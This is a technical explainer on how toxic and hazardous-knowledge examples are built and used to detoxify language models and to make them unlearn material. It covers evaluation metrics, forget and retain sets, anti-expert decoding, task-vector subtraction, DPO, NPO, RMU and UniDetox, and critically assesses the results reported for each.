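# Generating toxic data for language model detoxification and unlearning

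## What toxic data is for

Toxic data is a set of examples of what developers want a language model to stop producing or stop knowing. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. It learns to do this from huge quantities of text, most of it from the web, which includes insults and threats. Detoxification changes a model, or the way software samples words from it, so that it produces abusive, hateful or threatening language less often. Unlearning removes a chosen behaviour or body of knowledge from a trained model and keeps the rest. Both often need examples of the unwanted material.

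Toxic data here covers both toxic language and hazardous knowledge. Toxicity is a way of speaking, so a writer can usually restate an abusive sentence politely and keep its point. Hazardous knowledge is information that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance in biosecurity or cybersecurity, however politely it is written. The difference also matters for training. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) applied a training objective built for dangerous knowledge to toxicity. It reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for an objective they had designed for toxicity. The exact gap should be treated with some caution, because researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rival. Still, Atil and colleagues also found that the internal signal for toxicity changes from layer to layer of the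 network, which would explain why an intervention built around a single direction does poorly.

### Why clean text may not be enough

The obvious remedy for toxicity is to fine-tune the model on decent text. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. The base model is the model before any detoxification or unlearning. The target model is the one from which something is to be removed, as distinct from any model that only helps write the examples.

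Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried this remedy in *RealToxicityPrompts* and built the test that the field still uses to judge it. They scored sentences from a large web corpus from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier run by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first halves as prompts. About 22,000 of the prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic, and about 77,000 count as non-toxic.

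A tester has the model continue each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and scores every continuation. With $s_{ij}$ for the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and $N$ prompts, the two standard measures are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j \le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

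In words, expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the worst continuation, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts that yield at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Both describe a bad draw, not a typical one. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would correspond to only about 2.6% of single continuations being toxic. Both measures also rise with the number of tries, so a method sampled 10 times per prompt has an easier test than one sampled 25 times. (Gehman and colleagues sampled one especially slow method only 10 times, which flatters it.)

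A model that emits gibberish would pass this test, so researchers also report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 18 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

The base model was the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Gehman and colleagues continued its training on about 150,000 documents, the least toxic 2% of their web corpus. For comparison, they trained another copy on the most toxic 2%.

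| Model | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on held-out web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 18.04 |
| After further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 18.57 |
| After further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 18.53 |

Training on clean text clearly reduced toxicity and barely raised perplexity. It worked better than a word blocklist, which left the probability of toxic output at 0.81 on toxic prompts. But the model trained on clean text still produced something toxic for more than half of the toxic prompts and nearly a quarter of the harmless ones.

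This is probably partly because ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. Training on clean documents therefore makes clean sentences more likely in the contexts those documents contain. It makes insults less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, and it has little effect on what follows a hostile opening, since the clean corpus contains few of those. The steepest fall in the table came with no prompt, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Gehman and colleagues left open whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic text through further training, and proposed using hand-picked toxic documents as "negative examples" to steer generation.

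A year later, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did roughly what that proposal describes. It trained a copy of GPT-2 Large, called an anti-expert, on toxic comments and subtracted the copy's next-token scores from the base model's at every token. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the base model's toxicity probability was 0.520. Further training on the clean documents reduced it to 0.360, and the anti-expert alone reduced it to 0.191. The clean text changed the model's weights while the toxic text acted only during generation, so the difference can't be attributed to the data alone. Still, the result shows that toxic examples provide usable information about what to avoid.

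These experiments are old, and GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. Researchers also still detoxify models by training them on clean text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on detoxified text. But producing that text still depends on toxic text, because the procedure starts from a hate-speech dataset and trains a small toxic model on it.

Training on toxic examples also does not guarantee that a model loses the ability to produce toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after training on preference pairs, each made of two answers to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Toxic output fell, but the weight vectors that promote toxicity hardly changed, and every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied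 four models and called the explanation offered for this result, that the training dampens a few "toxic neurons", incomplete. Whatever the mechanism, a low toxicity score measures only what the model produced under test conditions, and the weights may still hold the ability to produce toxic text.

### The forget set and the retain set

Most unlearning methods that change a model's weights share one form. They start with a forget set, the examples that tell the method what to remove, and usually a retain set, the examples that tell it what to keep. Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

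$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r} \ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)$$

$D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss is small when the model no longer handles a forget example as it used to, though methods define this loss in quite different ways. The retain loss is small when the model still predicts ordinary text well, or still behaves on it as the base model did. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. At $\lambda = 0$, nothing in the objective preserves the model's other abilities, so a model that fails at everything can still have a small forget loss.

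Only these two sets specify the target, since the formula contains no definition of "abuse" or "biosecurity". Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, call building good forget sets a major bottleneck. Because the method averages over the forget set, a kind of abuse that makes up 1% of the set contributes roughly 1% of the forgetting pressure, however much harm it does in the world.

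Forget examples need not come from the model's original training text. The survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) lists other sources, including text extracted from the model itself and text synthesised from a description of the concept to be unlearned. It says the effect must generalise from the examples to similar material. It also argues that working from bad examples is practical because user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) yield harmful samples cheaply, whereas good answers often require paid human writers.

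One recent method, *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), does not use a forget set. It specifies only what to keep and has the model forget everything else, on the grounds that nobody can anticipate every harmful query. The model therefore also loses any harmless knowledge that was not specified. That may suit a narrow product whose uses its developers can list in advance, but it hardly suits a general assistant, which still needs a forget set.

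### What the data has to do

Toxic data has to meet three demands:

1. It covers the harm in its variety.
2. It differs from acceptable text only in the harm.
3. It still works when some labels are wrong or the target model changes.

Data that meets all three is "robust" in the sense used here.

Toxic examples need to cover varied wording because a model can unlearn only the wording it was shown. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes knowledge that resurfaces under paraphrased or indirect questions, and calls this under-forgetting. With toxicity, the examples may cover too little vocabulary. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had language models write toxic versions of neutral sentences and found that the models relied heavily on a few swear words. Systems trained on this data to rewrite toxic sentences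 politely did worse than one trained on human examples. Their task was rewriting, not unlearning, but a forget set with the same narrow vocabulary would presumably fail to remove rarer insults.

Examples need to differ only in the harm because the formula can remove anything that is common in the forget set and rare in the retain set, whether or not it is harmful. If all the toxic examples are short forum comments and all the retained ones are encyclopedia articles, the model may get worse at handling forum comments in general. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* calls the loss of unrelated knowledge over-forgetting, and argues that the retain set in effect defines the boundary of what the model forgets.

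Matched pairs give the most direct contrast between toxic and non-toxic text. In ParaDetox, a dataset that *CausalDetox* (2026) uses for evaluation alongside a synthetic one of its own, each toxic sentence comes with three human rewrites that remove the abuse. A looser match also seems to help. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues paired their anti-expert with an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments from the same source. Compared with the anti-expert alone, the pair reduced toxicity probability from 0.191 to 0.128 and made the output more fluent, lowering its perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model from 52 to 32. The unmodified base model's perplexity was 25. Liu and colleagues attributed the anti-expert's poor fluency on its own to weak contrast. The expert alone achieved little, with a toxicity probability of 0.464, so most of the benefit came from combining the two.

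Some errors are bound to get into toxic data. When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective API by hand, their judgments agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) masked tokens in a hazardous-knowledge forget set, had the target model rewrite it, and added watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the wording). Unlearning worked about as well as with the original text, as long as no more than roughly 30% of the tokens were masked. However, these alterations largely preserve the meaning, so the experiments do not test the effect of labelling a harmless sentence as toxic.

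A forget set made for one model may not suit another, because models have not all learned the same facts. *Confess What You Know* (2026) builds question-and-answer forget sets without access to the original data, then discards the pairs whose answers the target model does not reliably reproduce. In a test on 20 fictitious authors, this cut the set from 757 pairs to 300 and brought it closer to the facts the model had learned. The filtering makes sense for that model, but it would presumably have to be repeated for a successor that had learned different facts.

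### How far to trust the scores

Most toxicity figures rely on Perspective API, whose scores are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. By their account, a score of 0.5 is a conventional cutoff rather than a 50% chance that the text is toxic.

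Jigsaw also retrained Perspective API without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when another team rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net loss of 49% of the toxic prompts. Toxicity scores from different years therefore can't be safely compared. Comparisons within one study, scored at one time, are more reliable, but even these can be circular. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API both to select their clean documents and to grade the model trained on them, so a flaw in the classifier would affect both steps. Early versions, for example, scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A forget set selected by such a classifier could teach a model to avoid mentioning gay people.

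Jigsaw will also shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to reproduce the older scores, though Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets.

Collateral damage, the loss of abilities the model was meant to keep, needs separate tests. Perplexity detects broken language but can miss lost knowledge, so researchers usually add MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects on which random guessing scores 25%. MMLU can also miss serious damage. Zhu and colleagues, who also test grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA), applied a common unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using a forget set that an earlier team had scraped from cybersecurity sources. The MMLU score barely changed, from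 0.596 to 0.597, but the GSM8K score fell from 0.502 to 0.045.

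## How toxic examples change a model

Developers can use toxic examples in roughly four ways. Two methods train a deliberately toxic copy of the model, then subtract it from the base model's predictions or weights. The other two train the target model directly, on preference pairs or on a forget set. Each method is sensitive to different faults in the data. For instance, a few wrong labels among 160,000 comments should do little harm to a toxic copy, but a similar share can come to dominate training on preference pairs.

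### Subtracting a toxic model's predictions

DExperts leaves the base model's weights alone and acts while the model writes. At every step, the base model and the anti-expert each assign a probability to every possible next token. When the anti-expert works alone, the software combines the two as

$$\text{score}(x_t) = (1+\beta)\,\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \beta\,\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

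where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\beta$ sets the strength. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum turns them back into probabilities, so the new probability of a token is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}^{1+\beta} / p_{\text{toxic}}^{\beta}$. At $\beta = 0$ the base model is unchanged.

An invented example with three possible next words and $\beta = 1$ shows what can go wrong:

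| Next word | Base model | Anti-expert | Result with anti-expert alone | Result with a matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "friend" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| "you" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| an insult | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.036 | 0.021 |

Using the anti-expert alone makes the insult 5.6 times less likely, but it also makes the harmless "you" 4.6 times less likely. Abusive comments tend to address somebody, so the anti-expert has learned to give "you" a high probability, and the subtraction suppresses that word along with the insult.

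The last column adds an expert trained on polite comments from the same forum, which gives the three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The score then becomes $\log p_{\text{base}} + \beta(\log p_{\text{expert}} - \log p_{\text{toxic}})$. Polite commenters say "you" as often as abusive ones, so the two terms cancel for that word. "You" still loses some probability because "friend" gains so much, but it is now six times as likely as the insult. With the anti-expert alone, it was only 1.8 times as likely, barely above the base model's 1.5.

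The real results show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues measured variety by counting the distinct three-token sequences in each model's output, relative to its length. The anti-expert alone reduced this measure from 0.85 to 0.73, while the matched pair kept it at 0.84. The researchers used a strength of 2, at which "you" in the invented example would fall below 0.01. An anti-expert alone seems to give little guidance about what to write. In a sentiment test with prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, a negative anti-expert alone produced positive text only 4% of the time, compared with 36% for a matched pair.

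For this method, the worst fault in a dataset is probably a lack of acceptable text from the same source as the toxic text. The amount of toxic text matters much less. Liu and colleagues trained on about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones, but about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the toxic set, were enough to reduce toxicity to roughly the level of the best earlier method. That took about three minutes on one graphics processor.

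Subtraction can also make rare tokens too likely. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of 0.001 under the base model and 0.000001 under the anti-expert. In the example with the anti-expert alone, it would receive about 26% of the new probability, only because toxic comments almost never contain it. Liu and colleagues therefore discard the base model's unlikely tokens before subtracting.

The anti-expert does not need to be as large as the model it steers. GPT-2 Small worked slightly better than GPT-2 Large as the expert and anti-expert, with a toxicity probability of 0.118 against 0.128. The large pair also steered GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could reach only through OpenAI's interface, and reduced its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. The difference was smaller in human ratings. Raters judged the steered GPT-2 less toxic than the original more often than the reverse,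 by 10 percentage points, and found the two equally fluent. This is to be expected because raters compared single continuations, most of which are harmless anyway, while toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25.

The method has to run the extra models for every token, and they must share the base model's vocabulary. It also leaves the base model as toxic as before, so anyone who has the base model's weights can leave out the subtraction.

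In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method in parallel. They trained their anti-expert on 130,000 toxic texts that GPT-2 itself had produced. At each step they kept the base model's 10, 20 or 40 most likely tokens, then ranked these only by how low their probability was under the anti-expert. With 10 tokens, average toxicity fell from 0.49 to 0.26 on highly toxic prompts and from 0.22 to 0.14 on creative-writing prompts. But this version discards the base model's probabilities for the tokens it keeps. In the invented example, it would give "you" 0.14 and the insult 0.17, making the insult more likely.

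*Detoxification for LLM* uses a gentler version, on the grounds that ordinary contrastive decoding (favouring words that one model finds likelier than another does) suppresses too many informative words. It penalises only the tokens whose probability the toxic model raises most, and the penalty is larger where the two models' predictions differ more. In the invented example, the anti-expert doubles the insult's probability and raises that of "you" by two thirds, so a penalty on one token would apply to the insult and not to "you". This decoding was used to rewrite hate speech politely, and GPT-2 XL was then trained on the result. The toxicity probability was 0.26, compared with 0.48 when the rewriting used instructions alone. Because that comparison removes the subtraction altogether, it shows that the toxic model helps but not that the gentler version works better than the ordinary one.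 The benefit nearly vanished when a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting.

### Subtracting a toxic model's weights

The second method subtracts the toxic copy once and for all. Fine-tuning on toxic text moves the weights from $\theta_{\text{base}}$ to $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$. The difference is the task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - \lambda\tau$$

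Here $\lambda$ sets how far to move the model in the opposite direction. (It is different from the retain weight $\lambda$ in the unlearning formula.) The result is an ordinary model that runs at normal speed.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tested this on GPT-2, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. They fine-tuned on comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and kept the largest that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5. They then generated 1,000 texts from an opening chosen to invite controversy and scored them with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. For GPT-2 Large the results were:

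| Version of the model | Toxic generations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | more than 10¹⁰ |

The random vector matches the task vector's size in each layer but changed nothing, which shows that the task vector's direction matters. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the toxic comments badly, eliminated toxic output by destroying the model. Subtracting the toxic vector led to lower toxicity and lower perplexity than training on non-toxic comments.

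The effect was smaller in smaller models. Toxic generations fell from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small. The drop for GPT-2 Small is 12 texts in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. A model fine-tuned on abusive comments learns to write abuse, but it also learns to write short, informal, opinionated text on the topics the commenters were arguing about, and subtracting the vector reverses all of these changes. Toxic examples that share a style or topic are therefore especially damaging with this method, because no second model cancels what they have in common and the change affects every later use of the model. Later refinements try to remove this shared part of the vector before subtracting it.

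Results on larger models suggest the problem is serious. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) subtracted vectors trained on hate speech from three models of about 7 billion parameters. With $\lambda$ at 0.14, output perplexity rose from 17 to 26 for OPT, from 9 to 73 for LLaMA-2 and from 11 to 276 for Falcon. Even with $\lambda$ tuned for each model, Falcon's toxicity probability fell only from 0.60 to 0.52. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 39.3% to 29.9%, a loss of about two thirds of its margin over random guessing.

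Subtraction also has a limit that better data can't easily remove. In image classification, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction removed more of an ability when fine-tuning had improved it more. They suggest that if fine-tuning barely changes a model, the vector gives no clear direction to reverse. The method would then work worst on the models that most need it, those that are already very abusive.

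### Training on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no toxic copy. It trains the target model on preference pairs, in which an acceptable answer $y^+$ to a prompt $x$ is the preferred one and a toxic answer $y^-$ the rejected one. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training. The method compares how much each answer's log-probability has changed:

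$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, often around 0.1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin $m$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the acceptable answer becomes more likely relative to the toxic one.

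A good pair has a toxic and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, which provides the contrast that a lone anti-expert lacks. If both answers contain "you" in the same place, the gradients for that word largely cancel. But if every acceptable answer is a short refusal, the model can widen the margin between the two answers just by learning to refuse.

The loss depends only on the difference between the change in the acceptable answer's log-probability and the change in the toxic answer's. If the acceptable answer's log-probability rises by 10 and the toxic answer's falls by 20, the margin is 30. If they fall by 5 and 35 instead, the margin is still 30, so the loss is the same. But in the second case the model has become less likely to give either answer, and the probability has gone to other answers that nobody labelled.

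Reversed labels are probably the most harmful fault in preference data. The gradient shows why:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ makes training concentrate on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. If $\beta = 0.1$ and correctly labelled pairs have reached a margin of 30, each has a weight of about 0.05. A pair with its labels reversed, on which the model has learned to prefer the "rejected" polite answer, has a margin of about −30 and a weight of 0.95. If 5% of the pairs are reversed, their total weight is about equal to that of the other 95%, and they train the model towards abuse. This calculation assumes that the model has not begun to memorise the reversed pairs, which would reduce their weight but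 would also mean that it had learned some abuse.

A developer who labels answers with a toxicity classifier can reduce this risk by keeping only pairs whose answers have very different scores. However, this favours blatant insults over the subtler abuse that classifiers score less confidently. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Sample* (Zhao et al., 2025) adapts DPO to use a variety of toxic answers. The studies of GPT-2's nearly unchanged weights suggest that training on even well-labelled pairs may leave a model able to write abuse.

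### Training on a forget set

Forget losses use toxic or hazardous examples that are not paired with a preferred alternative. Each of the three losses below can be used as $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ in the general unlearning formula.

**Gradient ascent** is the simplest. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of a text, and gradient ascent lowers it:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}}(x;\theta) = \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

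This loss has no minimum, because a log-probability can always fall further. Reducing a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.00001, though the second change has no practical value. The gradient with respect to the token's score also stays large, because its size is $1 - p$, which is close to 1 when the token is already very unlikely.

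The sum also treats all tokens alike. If two words in a twenty-word comment are abusive, the loss also lowers the probability of the other eighteen. The damage therefore comes from the ordinary language in the forget examples, and nearly all toxic text contains some. The perplexity above 10¹⁰ in the GPT-2 experiment shows how severe the damage can be. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a perplexity of about 50,000. After gradient ascent, the model gave the correct tokens far lower probability than random guessing would. Detoxify gave GPT-2 Large's output an average toxicity of 0.45 but marked none of it as toxic, which suggests that a classifier's scores on gibberish mean little.

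A retain loss or early stopping can counteract some of this damage. In image classification, Ilharco and colleagues mixed the weights of the ruined model with those of the original. Some mixtures removed the unwanted task with less damage to other tasks than subtracting a task vector caused. Gradient ascent may therefore move the weights in a useful direction but go too far, though they show this for image models and not for toxic language.

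**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is gradient ascent with a brake. It takes the DPO loss, removes the preferred answer and rescales what remains:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(x;\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The loss's gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and approaches 0 as the example becomes much less likely than it was. The loss can't fall below zero, so making a very unlikely text even less likely reduces the loss far less than it would in gradient ascent.

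The brake depends on the probability of the whole text, so it is sensitive to length. Suppose every token has become about 10% less likely, a fall of 0.1 in log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, updates on a 20-token comment keep 90% of their original weight. Updates on a 200-token passage keep only 24%, although the model still predicts each word nearly as well as before. In a forget set that mixes short insults with long technical passages, NPO may therefore have little effect on the passages long before the model has lost what they contain. Splitting all examples to a similar length should help. A small $\beta$ weakens the brake and makes NPO behave more like gradient ascent, while a large one makes training stop sooner.

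**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) ignores the model's predictions and works on its internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Let $h_\theta(x_t)$ be the activations at one chosen layer for token $x_t$, $h_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$ those of a frozen copy, $u$ a random direction fixed before training, and $c$ a positive constant. The two losses, averaged over tokens, are

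$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \big\lVert h_\theta(x_t) - c\,u \big\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{retain}} = \big\lVert h_\theta(x_t) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_t) \big\rVert^2$$

The first loss pushes the activations on forget text towards a single meaningless point, so later layers get no useful information from them. The second loss keeps the activations on retain text where they were. Because the target is finite, RMU does not diverge as gradient ascent does.

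But RMU, too, can remove whatever distinguishes the forget set from the retain set. If the forget set contains biology papers and the retain set contains only unrelated articles, the model may produce nonsense when a student asks about ordinary cell biology. The most damaging fault for RMU is therefore a retain set that lacks harmless text closely resembling the forget text. The Mistral experiment by Zhu and colleagues showed that such damage can go undetected by a general test like MMLU.

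Another weakness of RMU when the target is toxicity is that it steers at a single layer, while Atil and colleagues found that the toxicity signal changes between layers. RMU also usually updates only a few layers, so much of what the model learned may remain in the other layers.

### Turning the toxic model into training text

A toxic copy made for one model often can't be used to detoxify another. An anti-expert works only with models that share its vocabulary, and a task vector from GPT-2 can't be subtracted from LLaMA-2 because the two models' weights are arranged differently. Lu and colleagues' method, UniDetox, avoids this problem by using a toxic model to produce a small set of harmless text that developers can use to fine-tune any model.

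It begins with a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL, trained on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The original model and the toxic copy then jointly write new text, preferring tokens with a high score

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning on this text turns out to resemble subtracting a task vector. The toxic model's weights are $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau$. If $\tau$ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

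$$\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{base}}(x) + \tau \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

and substituting this into the score gives

$$s(x) \approx (-\tau)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

One step of ordinary training on $x$ moves the weights by $\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A text therefore has a high score when its training step points away from the toxic model. A text can score high without mentioning hate speech.

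The rare-token problem is extreme with the raw score. In the earlier example, the nonsense token's probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 give a ratio of 1,000, compared with 5 for "friend", so it would be chosen more than 99% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore exclude any token whose base probability is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. In the example the threshold is 0.05, which keeps all three real words and excludes the nonsense token. They report that halving the threshold usually makes little difference. But their table for that test lists identical toxicity, perplexity and diversity figures for GPT-2 XL and OPT, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

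They generated only 640 texts of up to 256 tokens each and trained GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-2-7B on them. For the test, the models continued prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, and Detoxify scored 25 continuations of each. The prompts covered the groups in the training data and also people with physical or mental disabilities, whom the selected hate speech did not target. Each cell gives the toxicity probability for groups in the training data, then for the unseen groups:

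| Target model | Base | DExperts, anti-expert only | Task vector | Plain GPT-2 XL text, rate 0.00001 | UniDetox, rate 0.00001 | UniDetox, rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.28 / 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.27 |
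| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.26 |

At the higher learning rate, text from GPT-2 XL clearly makes much larger models less toxic. UniDetox also takes less time. On one processor, it needed 2.5 hours for its single toxic copy and 1.9 hours for further training and tuning, compared with 23.5 hours to train a toxic copy of each of the four models. DExperts does slightly better than UniDetox on Falcon in Lu and colleagues' table, although they say that UniDetox gives the best result on all three larger models. DExperts also has the lower toxicity score from Perspective API, at 0.11 compared with 0.17 for UniDetox on the groups in the training data.

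*Detoxification for LLM* reran both methods on the same four models and got similar results, including the narrow lead for DExperts on Falcon (0.29 against 0.31). The paper proposes a competing method, so favoring either of these two would not have helped its case. It used the same hate speech, prompts and classifier, so it checks the calculation more than how widely the result applies. DExperts did poorly on GPT-2 XL, but it was run at a strength of 0.1, a twentieth of what Liu and colleagues had used. Lu and colleagues arrived at that strength by tuning for that model under a limit on how far rival methods could raise perplexity.

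Training on plain GPT-2 XL text, sampled without any toxic model, also reduced toxicity, from 0.60 to 0.46 on Falcon. The first-order theory doesn't predict this. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p(x)$ averages exactly zero over text sampled from a model's own distribution, so such text should not push GPT-2 XL in any particular direction. Something besides the first-order effect must be contributing to the reduction.

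Lu and colleagues report training on the plain text only at the lower learning rate. At that rate, UniDetox beats the plain text by just 0.01 to 0.06, and it also trained for more steps. The toxic examples probably do help, since this small advantage appears on all four models. But the large reductions all come from the higher rate, and without a plain-text run at that rate, these results can't show how much of those reductions is due to the toxic examples.

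Repetition may explain a good part of the rest. At the higher rate, training took 3,000 steps of eight texts each, or more than 37 passes over the same 640 texts. The most distinctive words in those texts come from American news and technology coverage. After training, the models wrote less varied text, with the measure of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.42 to 0.24 for LLaMA-2 and from 0.43 to 0.23 for Falcon. Perplexity also fell, which is consistent with more predictable output. A model whose writing becomes more like bland news prose will insult people less often, whichever group the prompt mentions.

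In the results for unseen groups, toxicity towards people with disabilities fell about as much as toxicity towards the other groups, and for OPT it fell further, from 0.82 to 0.17. That could mean that the toxic model learned something general about abuse from the hate speech, or that the distilled text made the models blander in general. The test also varies only the target of the abuse. All the prompts come from one dataset and share its style, so the test provides little evidence about, for example, threats or harassment in a chat.

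Training on the distilled text at the higher learning rate lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 34.4% to 30.2% for OPT, from 39.3% to 34.0% for Falcon and from 41.7% to 36.3% for LLaMA-2. Plain GPT-2 XL text lowered Falcon's accuracy nearly as much and reduced LLaMA-2's to 37.8%, so most of the loss in those two models seems to come from training on text from a weaker model. OPT's accuracy barely fell after training on the plain text.

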